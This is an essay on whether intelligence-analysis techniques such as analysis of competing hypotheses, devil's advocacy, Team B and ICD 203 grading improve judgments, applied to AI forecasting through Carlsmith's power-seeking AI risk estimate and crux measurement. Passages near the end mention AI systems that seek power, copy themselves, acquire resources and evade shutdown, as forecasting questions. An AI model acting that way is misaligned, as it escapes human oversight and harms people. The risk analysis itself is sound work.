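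Heuer never clearly defined "consistent". It could mean that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true, that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence, or just that the two seem to go together. Analysts who follow the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook judge how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, which is the probability used in Bayes' rule. But as *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) points out, they then score each judgement from 0 to 4 and add up the scores, so they aren't using Heuer's method.

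### Whether ACH reduces bias

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004; published in a journal under the same title by Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 employees of a research company investigated the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. Half had experience as intelligence analysts. They considered three hypotheses: a crewman had rammed the powder bags too hard, static electricity had ignited the powder, or the gun captain had planted a device. They read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the hypotheses after each round. Twelve participants, chosen at random, learned ACH from a tutorial and filled in a matrix as they read. The others filled one in at the end.

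The researchers ordered the evidence so that static electricity looked like a weak explanation at first but, in their judgment, was the best one by the end. ACH users raised static electricity from 23 points to 32, while the others lowered it from 30 to 29. Both groups still ranked the ramming first, and the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers also measured whether people who favoured a hypothesis gave it better ratings on the next batch of evidence. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, again not a significant difference. Among people who had never worked as analysts, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. That difference was significant but came from only twelve people. ACH made no difference to the experienced analysts. People in both groups gave more weight to evidence for the hypothesis they already preferred, but they rarely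 mistook contrary evidence for support. The experiment couldn't test accuracy because nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion.

Martha Whitesmith ran another test in 2016, using a disguised version of the intelligence on Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons. Only seven of her 46 participants were intelligence analysts. The ACH group used the version of the method that the UK Cabinet Office taught. Karvetski and Mandel report that she found ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people received the evidence. With so few participants, she had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit, so the result rules out only a large one.

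In a bigger experiment, 191 law students judged whether a suspect was guilty and chose what further evidence to seek. Students with and without ACH training both preferred questions that could clear the suspect, and both lowered their estimates of guilt after collecting more evidence. Only about a third of the trained students said they had used the matrix. The training could hardly have reduced confirmation bias in this experiment, because the untrained students didn't show it.

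### Whether ACH makes judgments more accurate

In 1999, Folker found that ACH helped intelligence analysts solve one problem but not another. Mandel and colleagues ran a more precise test on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience. The analysts had to work out which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also knew 12 facts about the man, such as that he had a job and didn't practise a religion, and how common each trait was in each tribe. If the traits are independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. A randomly chosen half of the analysts took ACH training first and then used the method on the problem. The other half tackled the problem however they liked and trained afterwards.

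The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the control group and 33 for random numbers. The difference between the two groups wasn't significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2-point advantage for ACH to an 11-point disadvantage, so a substantial benefit on this problem is unlikely. Both groups would have done better to ignore everything about the man and repeat the tribes' population shares, which would have been off by only 9.5 points.

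ACH users were better at judging which clues mattered: their ratings of each clue's usefulness correlated 0.68 on average with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the control group. But this didn't make them more accurate. In the control group, analysts who judged clues better also gave better probabilities, while in the ACH group the two were almost unrelated. Mandel and colleagues speculate that working across the rows makes people think about each clue, but that the crude sum at the end discards what they have learned.

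Dhami and colleagues then studied what the same 50 analysts had written while solving the problem. Only five of the 25 ACH users had counted just the inconsistent evidence, as Heuer recommended, while 19 had added up the evidence on both sides. Three ACH users had used the population shares, compared with 13 analysts in the control group. The right tribe was chosen by 36% of ACH users and 33% of the control group, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

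These workings show that most of the ACH users weren't fully using ACH, and that 14 people in the control group drew a similar matrix without being told to. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what happens when an agency teaches ACH. It is weaker evidence about Heuer's scoring rule, and the case against that rule comes mainly from the arithmetic.

### Correcting probabilities that don't add up

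The man had to belong to one of the four tribes, so the analysts' four probabilities should have added up to 100%. On average they added up to 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the control group. The analysts also judged whether he came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, and those two probabilities added up to 95% and 98% in the two groups, respectively. This is an example of the unpacking effect, in which people tend to give a possibility a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately.

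Mandel and colleagues corrected the estimates with a method called coherentization, which replaces a set of probabilities with the closest set that obeys the laws of probability. If an analyst's estimates are $y_1, \ldots, y_k$, it finds the corrected values $c_1, \ldots, c_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_i - c_i)^2 \quad \text{where} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i = 1 \ \text{and every} \ c_i \geq 0$$

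For example, estimates of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to 1.2. Subtracting 0.05 from each gives 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25, which add up to 1. Sharing out the excess equally gives the closest set of probabilities that adds up to 1, unless it would push one of them below zero.

This reduced the average error across all 50 analysts by 35%, from 23 points to 15, and almost eliminated the difference between the two groups. Dividing each estimate by the total is easier and reduced the error more, to 13 points. When the researchers coherentized everybody's estimates and then averaged them, the error fell to 9 points, 61% lower than at the start. Groups of three analysts were enough to get most of the gain from averaging.

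The improvement is real, but the starting point was very poor. Giving each tribe 25% would have produced an error of 13.5 points, and the typical corrected estimate was no better. The average of all 50 analysts was only about as accurate as the population shares they had been given. Averaging random numbers reduced the error about as much as averaging the analysts' estimates did. But averaging more analysts also improved the ranking of the tribes, which didn't happen with random numbers, so the analysts' estimates did contain some useful information.

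### Vague evidence and repeated evidence

Most intelligence doesn't come with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel tested people with more realistic evidence. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which either a gang member or a street artist had painted graffiti. In each case, a background check described one of the two as "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with different reliability ratings made claims about the suspect. Participants first gave the probability they thought each phrase or rating implied, so the researchers could use Bayes' rule to calculate what each person should conclude from their own numbers. The cases had no known answers, so the study could measure consistency but not accuracy.

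ACH users came no closer to Bayes' rule than people who used no particular method, and their two probabilities were no more likely to add up to 100%. The six cases formed three pairs, and the two cases in each pair were identical except that the gang member and the street artist were swapped. ACH users' answers differed by 22 points within a pair, compared with 18 for the control group, a borderline statistically significant difference.

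ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim from an informant they thought was as likely to be wrong as right should have had no effect on their ratings, but it had about 30% of the effect of a claim they considered certain. At that rate, three or four worthless reports could cancel out a conclusive one. The researchers didn't collect these ratings from the control group, which may have made the same mistake.

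Overlapping evidence causes a similar problem. Karvetski and Mandel describe another experiment, which they ran with Irwin, in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. The group's averaged probabilities were also less accurate after people used ACH than before.

In 2024, Dhami followed up with two more experiments. The first tested the layout of the matrix on 161 staff and students at a British university. Participants were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when each hypothesis had a row and each item of evidence had a column, the reverse of Heuer's layout.

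The second study gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets problems designed to reveal how they weighed evidence. About 66% balanced the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. In one pair of problems, a change in the credibility of the evidence should have changed the answer. Nearly everyone who balanced the evidence changed their answer, but only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence did. That last group had only about nine people, but if most analysts already weigh both sides, a method that tells them to ignore one could make their judgments worse.

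### What defenders of ACH can reply

One reply is that these problems are too artificial, because real analysts have to deal with ambiguous evidence and dishonest sources, and nobody gives them a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues see no reason why a method that doesn't help with an easy problem should help with a hard one. Their argument is reasonable for the scoring rule but less so for ACH's first step, in which analysts think of hypotheses. The tribe problem listed all four possibilities, so it couldn't show whether ACH helps people notice one they would otherwise have missed.

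Defenders can also blame the training, which lasted half a day. The analysts' workings show that many hadn't mastered the method, so more practice might produce better results. But people may not want to use it even when they know how. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH despite training and repeated instructions. Better training might also do harm if it persuaded people to stop counting supporting evidence.

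Heuer mainly wanted ACH to help analysts rank hypotheses rather than assign accurate probabilities, but Mandel and colleagues found that the ACH group's rankings were no better than the control group's. Dhami and colleagues found that 80% of ACH users had at least two hypotheses tied, compared with 19% of the control analysts whose rankings they could check.

A matrix also leaves a record that others can audit. The records in this experiment weren't very reliable. Only one of the 25 ACH users applied the ratings consistently from item to item, and nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, though a reviewer can spot that kind of mismatch. Sixty per cent of ACH users checked whether their conclusion depended on a particular assumption, compared with 4% of the control group, and 72% of ACH users named at least one future event to watch for. These habits could be valuable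 even if they didn't help with the tribe problem, where no further evidence was coming.

Heuer thought that colleagues who disagreed could use a shared matrix to find exactly where they differed. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. According to Dhami and colleagues, nine groups of three students used a collaborative version of ACH in a 2008 experiment, and all still showed confirmation bias. The bias was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. Every group used ACH, so the experiment couldn't show whether the groups would have done better or worse without it.

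### Using a matrix for AI forecasts

None of these experiments asked people to predict the future, so they are only indirect evidence about AI forecasting. Several also share authors, and two analyse the same 50 people. The problem with the scoring rule applies to any subject, however, and would particularly affect AI forecasters because they rarely find evidence that is impossible under one hypothesis. Most of their evidence is only modestly more probable under one hypothesis than another, as in the example above.

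A ranking is also too crude for timeline forecasts. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance to superhuman AI before 2029 and one who gives it 45% both rank "not before 2029" first, though the difference could matter a great deal to a government or company.

Having a column for each hypothesis is more useful than the scores. A column for a stall makes it harder to count every new benchmark record as support for rapid progress, and the British analysts' better ratings of clues suggest that this part of ACH may help. A forecaster can write a rough probability in each cell instead of a mark, add a row for the starting probabilities, and multiply down the columns. The probabilities will be debatable, but other people can see each one and challenge it.

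Multiplying probabilities works only for independent pieces of evidence, but AI benchmarks often measure similar abilities. If one new model sets records on five coding tests, the results belong in a single row, with one probability for the whole set under each hypothesis.

Forecasters can check for the unpacking effect without a matrix. Suppose someone separately gives 30% to AI automating AI research before 2028, 45% to it happening from 2028 to 2032, and 45% to a later date or never. These estimates total 120%. Coherentization would change them to about 23%, 38% and 38%, while dividing by the total would give 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%. Either correction would noticeably lower the 30% that people are most likely to quote.

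## Assigned critics and analytic standards in intelligence agencies

Analysts who fill in a matrix are testing their own conclusions, but agencies can also give that job to someone else. A devil's advocate is a colleague whom a manager appoints to argue against the group's conclusion, regardless of the colleague's own view. A red team argues from an adversary's position, for example by working out how a foreign government would respond to sanctions. A rival team gets the same evidence as the original analysts and writes a competing estimate. In a key assumptions check, the analysts themselves list what their conclusion takes for granted and test each item.

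Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) reviewed such techniques for the research organisation RAND in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. They report that US agencies used them much more after wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but did little to find out whether the techniques worked.

### Critics who mean it and critics who don't

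The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an assigned critic stimulates a group as much as a sincere one. In an experiment she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant discussed a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Each participant learned that two of the others also preferred a low award. The third either agreed or argued for a high award. The dissenter always made the same arguments, but some participants believed the dissenter was sincere, while others believed the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

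Participants who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their original view. In a follow-up by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), the devil's advocate's real opinion matched the assigned position, contradicted it or was unknown to the group. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of these advocates. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

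*Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* (Coulthart, 2015) was more positive about devil's advocacy. Coulthart reviewed research on 12 techniques, also covered in his 2017 article, and found moderate to strong evidence for three: devil's advocacy, brainstorming and ACH. The two results are compatible if an assigned critic is better than no critic but worse than a sincere one. Coulthart also concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis, and that weighing evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. Later experiments on British analysts suggest that he was too generous to ACH, so his findings on the other two techniques also call for some caution.

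Nemeth's counts of thoughts and assessments of solutions do not measure forecasting accuracy, and a group might think more widely but still settle on a worse probability.

### Team B

A famous case of sincere dissent began in 1976. Critics had complained that US agencies' regular National Intelligence Estimates of Soviet strategic forces kept underestimating the threat. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates-A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability and Objectives*, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board initiated an experiment in which outsiders, who became known as Team B, would write a competing assessment. CIA head William Colby had refused the idea because he doubted that an ad hoc group could do a more thorough job, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, approved it.

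Team B accused the CIA of concentrating on hard data about weapons and neglecting Soviet intentions, but its own estimates held up badly. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* cites the historian Anne Hessing Cahn, who found that growth in Soviet military spending was slowing just as Team B described an intense build-up. Some of the CIA figures that Team B thought too low were already too high. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes the scholar Raymond Garthoff, who concluded that virtually all of the team's criticisms proved wrong. For example, Team B thought the Soviet Union might build 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had built fewer than half that number by then.

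Cahn also pointed to a mistake in Team B's reasoning. Team B had found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, yet suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one. American intelligence was surely more likely to find traces of such a system if it existed than if it didn't, so finding none should have lowered the estimated probability that it existed, if only slightly.

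The exercise still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) praises Team B for noticing bad habits, such as rivalry between agencies and a tendency to study each Soviet weapons programme in isolation, and argues that some of them persist. This may be right, since a critic can spot poor reasoning and still offer a worse estimate. The larger problem was probably how the team was chosen. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* notes its hardline membership. The members believed their own criticisms, as Nemeth would recommend, but they leaned the same way, so none of them was likely to ask whether the CIA's figures were too high.

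### Checking assumptions, and what RAND found

Artner and colleagues describe how a CIA paper used a key assumptions check. Its analysts:

1. identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment;
2. weighed the evidence for and against each one and noted gaps in it;
3. asked what would follow if the assumption was mistaken;
4. looked for signs that the assumption used to be true but no longer was;
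5. recorded how confident they were in each assumption, who disagreed, and how much the conclusion depended on it.

The last step is useful because a critic might otherwise concentrate on the shakiest assumption even if the conclusion barely depends on it.

The paper was one of 63 intelligence documents that Artner and colleagues read. Only 18 of them visibly used any structured technique, most often alternative scenarios. When Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one US agency, a third said they never used the techniques. He found no significant link between use and time pressure, although nearly all of RAND's interviewees said that many analysts found the techniques too time-consuming.

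RAND's reviewers thought the documents that used structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes than the others, which mostly assumed that current trends would continue. This is limited evidence for the techniques, because a paper that uses alternative scenarios will contain alternatives almost by definition. The reviewers didn't check whether any of the forecasts came true. They also mention two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Supporters of scenarios reply that agencies use them to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which will happen. That is a fair reason to use scenarios in planning, but it doesn't show that they improve probability estimates.

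One document in the sample presented two competing views of a country's political future, in the style of Team A and Team B. It didn't say whether analysts actually disagreed or were only playing roles, and it gave no signs to watch for that would show which view was right. Another document, somewhat like a red team's work, described scenarios from a foreign government's viewpoint but didn't make clear whether that government was considering them. In both cases, readers couldn't tell how much weight the alternative deserved.

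### Grading the reasoning

The US government also tries to build dissent into every report. Congress demanded better analytic standards in 2004, and the Director of National Intelligence set them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. The directive requires analysts to consider alternatives, explain their uncertainty, and separate evidence from assumptions. It also assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely", which means 55–80%. Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis, had shown the need for this when he asked colleagues what they had meant by "serious possibility" in a 1951 estimate and got answers ranging from 20% to 80%.

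An office under the Director grades reports against these standards. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people using the office's grading scale agree with one another. They recruited 15 people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience marking essays. After two hours of training, each graded the same 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems.

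The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports, as opposed to differences between raters. It was 0.37 for a single rater, which counts as poor. Averaging several raters' scores helps because their quirks partly cancel out. If one rater's reliability is $r$, the reliability of an average over $k$ similar raters is

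$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.37$, this gives a reliability of about 0.64 for three raters and 0.90 for 15, close to the 0.61 and 0.90 that Marcoci and colleagues measured. They recommend at least three raters and warn that real reports would probably be harder to grade than these self-contained ones. Leaving out the standard for charts and other visuals improved reliability almost as much as doubling the number of raters.

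Raters can grade consistently and still reward the wrong thing. Several raters complained of "box-ticking", and one felt that the scale gave credit for "just putting headings and separating information". Another noticed that analysts who stated a probability without explaining it could get a "fair" grade, while those who tried to explain it and made a mistake lost marks. Analysts who learned this would explain their forecasts less.

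### Whether good grades go with good forecasts

No published study seems to link high ICD 203 ratings to accurate forecasts. Marcoci and colleagues leave the question open. The directive includes a standard for accurate judgments, but the scale they used graded it by whether a judgment was unclear, conditional or unconditional, and nobody compared the judgments with what happened. Artner and colleagues report that US agencies' own evaluation programmes didn't try to assess accuracy either. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't actively track accuracy.

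An agency could run the missing study by having several people grade old reports without knowing how events turned out, then comparing the grades with the forecasts' Brier scores. It would need several graders because unreliable grades make real correlations look weaker. If perfectly reliable grades had a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy, one rater's grades would have a correlation of only about $0.5 \times \sqrt{0.37} = 0.30$. A small study might fail to detect that correlation, and the agency might wrongly conclude that good reasoning makes no difference to accuracy.

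Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, defends structured techniques even if they improve accuracy only modestly. He argues that they make reasoning easier to follow, reduce the risk of catastrophic misjudgment, and leave a record from which analysts can learn. The record is useful if someone later compares it with events. But the claim about catastrophic misjudgment is also a claim about accuracy, and it is especially hard to test because catastrophes are rare.

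### Correcting a bias that isn't there

*Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) raises a more basic objection, which *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) restates. Agencies train analysts to avoid overconfidence, but forecasters can also be underconfident, and a warning against one error may push them towards the other. Anyone trying to correct a bias first needs to know its direction and size.

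They also argue that agencies neglect noise, the unsystematic scatter that makes two analysts reach different answers from the same evidence. Techniques with many loosely defined steps can increase it, because each step leaves the analyst with another choice. Bias and noise both contribute to error:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Here bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose analysts' estimates are on average 5 percentage points too high, with noise of 10 points. The mean squared error is $25 + 100 = 125$. A new procedure lowers the average estimate by 10 points, making it 5 points too low, and its extra steps increase the noise to 12. The mean squared error rises to $25 + 144 = 169$. The procedure has removed the overestimation, but the typical error has grown from about 11 points to 13.

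The best test of whether real analysts need to doubt themselves more is David Mandel and Alan Barnes's study of 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. According to their summary, reprinted in Yirka (2014), *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, the forecasts were well calibrated and distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't, and most of the remaining calibration error came from underconfidence. Mandel wrote in Policy Options that, excluding forecasts of exactly 50%, 94% were on the correct side of 50%. Analysts were even more underconfident when a question was harder or mattered more to policymakers.

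Pressing these analysts to doubt more would therefore have made their forecasts worse. The table shows how the expected Brier scores of an overconfident and an underconfident forecaster change when each moves their forecasts ten percentage points towards 50%.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | How often the event happens | Expected Brier score | Score after moving ten points towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
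| Overconfident | 90% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Underconfident | 80% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.13 |

An agency whose analysts are underconfident would do better to adjust their forecasts away from 50% afterward. One way is to raise the odds to a power. A power of 1.5 turns odds of 4 to 1 (80%) into 8 to 1 (89%) and leaves 50% unchanged. Mandel and Barnes found that this general kind of recalibration substantially reduced underconfidence in the analysts they studied.

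Confirmation bias, which many techniques target, may also be weaker than agencies assume. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* notes that earlier experiments found little evidence of it in British analysts.

The Canadian forecasts don't show that forecasters in general are too timid. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) note in *Judging political judgment* that 96% of these forecasts looked less than a year ahead. More than half earned Brier scores of 0 or 0.01, so many questions may have been easy. Mandel and Barnes later examined a larger set of forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* and found no evidence that easy topics explained most of the analysts' success. But the time horizons still differ from those in Tetlock's earlier research, where political experts did relatively poorly, especially on forecasts that often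 looked five or more years ahead. Those experts tended to have strong theories and didn't feel accountable for their answers, both of which favor overconfidence.

The Canadian analysts also worked under rules meant to encourage rigour. Barnes, who managed them, made them attach a number to each verbal probability and recorded what happened. Those rules may have contributed to the analysts' good calibration, and pressure to avoid mistakes may have made them underconfident, but it's impossible to separate these effects without a comparison group. The results are a reason not to add more warnings for these analysts, but they don't show that an agency should abolish its standards.

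Critics can also be useful in ways the Brier score doesn't measure. The score penalises a missed war and a false alarm equally, but a government may care far more about the missed war. A red team that finds a neglected route to disaster could therefore be worth paying for even if it makes the average forecast no better. Planners should then use its findings to prepare for a disaster, but forecasters need not raise the probability they assign to one.

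### Reviewers of an AI forecast

Forecasters of AI have tried something closer to sincere dissent. In 2021, Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in which he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability |
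|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically with advanced abilities | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive systems that do | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause great damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
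| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the premises' probabilities is about 5%. Laying out the forecast this way achieves much of what a key assumptions check does, because readers can see how far each premise could move the final probability. Certainty about the last premise would raise it only to 5.4%, but certainty about the third would raise it to 12.8%, so a critic with limited time should start with the third.

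Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and published their comments. Many reviewers gave their own probabilities, which differed widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, put the risk at 65%, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put it above 75%, and the philosopher David Thorstad put it far below 0.01%. The exercise was better designed than Team B because the reviewers gave their real opinions, which fell on both sides of Carlsmith's number. Soares also objected to the structure of the argument, because multiplying the probabilities of a long chain of premises can make the total misleadingly small, a problem that a check of the six premises alone could easily have missed.

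The reviews made the disagreement much clearer, since readers could see which premises divided the reviewers. No one knows whether they also made the forecast more accurate. Carlsmith had raised his estimate to above 10% by May 2022, but many other things could have changed his mind, and nobody can score a forecast about 2070 for decades unless the catastrophe happens before then.

A section on alternative views written by the forecasters themselves takes less work, but it can more easily become a formality. ICD 203 suggests a reasonable minimum: analysts should explain which assumptions each alternative depends on or how likely it is, and name events that would make it more likely. Artner and colleagues found that even some intelligence papers built around structured techniques failed to do this. An AI report that devotes three pages to slower progress but gives it no probability might look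 balanced without showing readers how seriously the forecasters took that possibility.

An organisation that appoints a critic must also decide whether the critic should argue for earlier or later dates. After the first-year grades for *AI 2027* showed slower progress than predicted, an organisation might have chosen a critic who argued for later dates. By November 2026, METR's findings had moved the same group of forecasters towards earlier dates. Because the record is so short, an organisation would be safer inviting one critic who expects faster progress and another who expects slower progress, and recording the forecasters' probabilities before either critic speaks.

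## Measuring which questions would change a forecaster's mind

Carlsmith's reviewers could see where they disagreed because he had split his forecast into six premises. Two people without such a document can try double crux, an informal technique that the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, popularised in the 2010s:

1. They state their disagreement as a precise claim.
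2. Each looks for their own cruxes for that claim.
3. They compare cruxes until they find one they share but answer differently. This is the double crux.
4. They discuss that question instead, or agree on a way to check it. If they get stuck, they repeat the process on the new question.

Erdil's question is whether AI could keep improving itself very rapidly on a fixed stock of computing power. It would be a double crux if Kokotajlo would also change his forecast on learning that AI couldn't. Looking for double cruxes keeps people from arguing about points that would change nobody's mind. But it doesn't require them to estimate how likely each answer is, so they might choose a question that matters only in a case neither expects.

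### Putting a number on a crux

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose authors include Tetlock, has developed a way to measure which questions would change a forecaster's mind. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues applied it in 2023 to 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI. The ultimate question, U, was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. A candidate crux, C, was a question that events would settle much sooner, usually by 2030.

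Each forecaster gave P(U), P(C) and P(U given C), the probability of a catastrophe if the answer to C is yes. The researchers calculated the probability if the answer is no from a rule that any consistent set of forecasts must obey:

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

Today's forecast is a weighted average of the two possible later ones, as in the earlier example of stalled AI models. A forecaster who expects to become more worried on balance should therefore be more worried already. One sceptic in the project estimated a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic then wrote, "Maybe that means my forecast is too low," and raised it tenfold.

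The value of information (VOI) is the size of the change a forecaster should expect from learning the answer to C:

$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,K\big(P(U \mid C),\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,K\big(P(U \mid \text{not } C),\,P(U)\big)$$

$$K(p,q) = p\log_{10}\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

$K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability $p$ is from an old one $q$. VOI is also the improvement a forecaster should expect in their logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

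The most informative question possible is U itself. Dividing a crux's VOI by the VOI of learning U gives its percent of maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues constructed two examples, one for each side of the dispute:

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| P(U) | 25% | 1% |
| P(C) | 20% | 20% |
| P(U given C) | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| P(U given not C) | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Expected absolute move | 7.5 points | 0.95 points |
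| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| VOI of learning U itself | 0.244 | 0.024 |
| Percent of maximum | about 5% | about 9.5% |

The concerned forecaster has a 20% chance of moving down by 18.8 points and an 80% chance of moving up by 4.7. Each possibility contributes 3.76 points to the expected size of the move, for a total of 7.5. The sceptic's crux, unlike the concerned forecaster's, is a bad sign. It has a 20% chance of raising the sceptic's forecast by 2.37 points and an 80% chance of lowering it by 0.59.

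A crux's percentage of the maximum VOI depends heavily on how VOI is measured, so a figure of 5% does not necessarily mean the crux is weak. Learning U would move the concerned forecaster by 37.5 points on average, so a move of 7.5 points is 20% of the largest possible. By the same measure, the sceptic's crux is worth 48%. If VOI were instead the expected improvement in the Brier score, the concerned forecaster's crux would be worth 4.7% and the sceptic's 1.4%, which reverses their ranking. Comparisons between a sceptic's cruxes and a concerned person's therefore require caution.

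### Why a dramatic event can score low

People sometimes use "crux" for any event that would change their mind drastically, however unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a red flag if it would make a forecaster much more worried. One of their red flags was a pair of AI disasters within three years of each other, where the first kills at least 10,000 people or causes at least $1 billion in damage and the second does at least ten times as much.

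The median sceptic said this would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%, but gave it only a 0.25% chance of happening by 2030. A forecaster with those numbers would expect the answer to move their forecast by 0.006 percentage points on average. The median score among sceptics was 0.01% of the maximum.

A low score means that the answer will probably be the one everybody expects, not that governments can safely ignore the event.

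Low probabilities also limit how far sceptics can expect to move. A forecaster at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later being above 1%, because those cases alone would bring the average of their possible later forecasts above 0.1%. This makes it hard to find a short-term question that could win over a consistent sceptic, even if the sceptic is wrong.

### Questions that narrow or widen a disagreement

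A question can matter a great deal to one person without bringing two people closer together. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much their disagreement should shrink once they learn the answer. If their probabilities are $a$ and $b$, the disagreement is the gap between the probabilities multiplied by the gap between the logarithms of their odds:

$$D(a,b) = (a-b)\left(\log_{10}\frac{a}{1-a} - \log_{10}\frac{b}{1-b}\right)$$

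This equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions added together. VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement expected later:

$$\text{VOD} = D_{\text{now}} - \big[w\,D_{\text{if } C} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{if not } C}\big]$$

The weight $w$ is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C, found by multiplying their odds, taking the square root and converting the result back to a probability. If the VOD is positive, C is a convergent crux and should bring the pair closer, while a negative VOD makes it a divergent crux that should push them apart.

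The ideal convergent crux is a question where two people agree on what each answer would imply for their forecasts but disagree on how likely each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who thinks extinction has a 1% chance, and Bob, who thinks it has a 40% chance. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice puts the chance of such growth at 1% and Bob puts it at 44%. Learning the answer would remove over 99% of their expected disagreement.

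The participants found nothing like this. Their best convergent crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and evade shutdown "in the wild". The researchers ranked every pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant by the share of their disagreement this question would remove. The median pair was Blake and Yael (both pseudonyms).

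| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the evaluator finds the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Probability that it finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The compromise weight is 22%, and the expected disagreement falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the 22.7-point gap and get 21.48 points. Averaging the two later gaps gives about 21.7. Either way, the best crux from eight weeks of work would remove only about one point of the gap.

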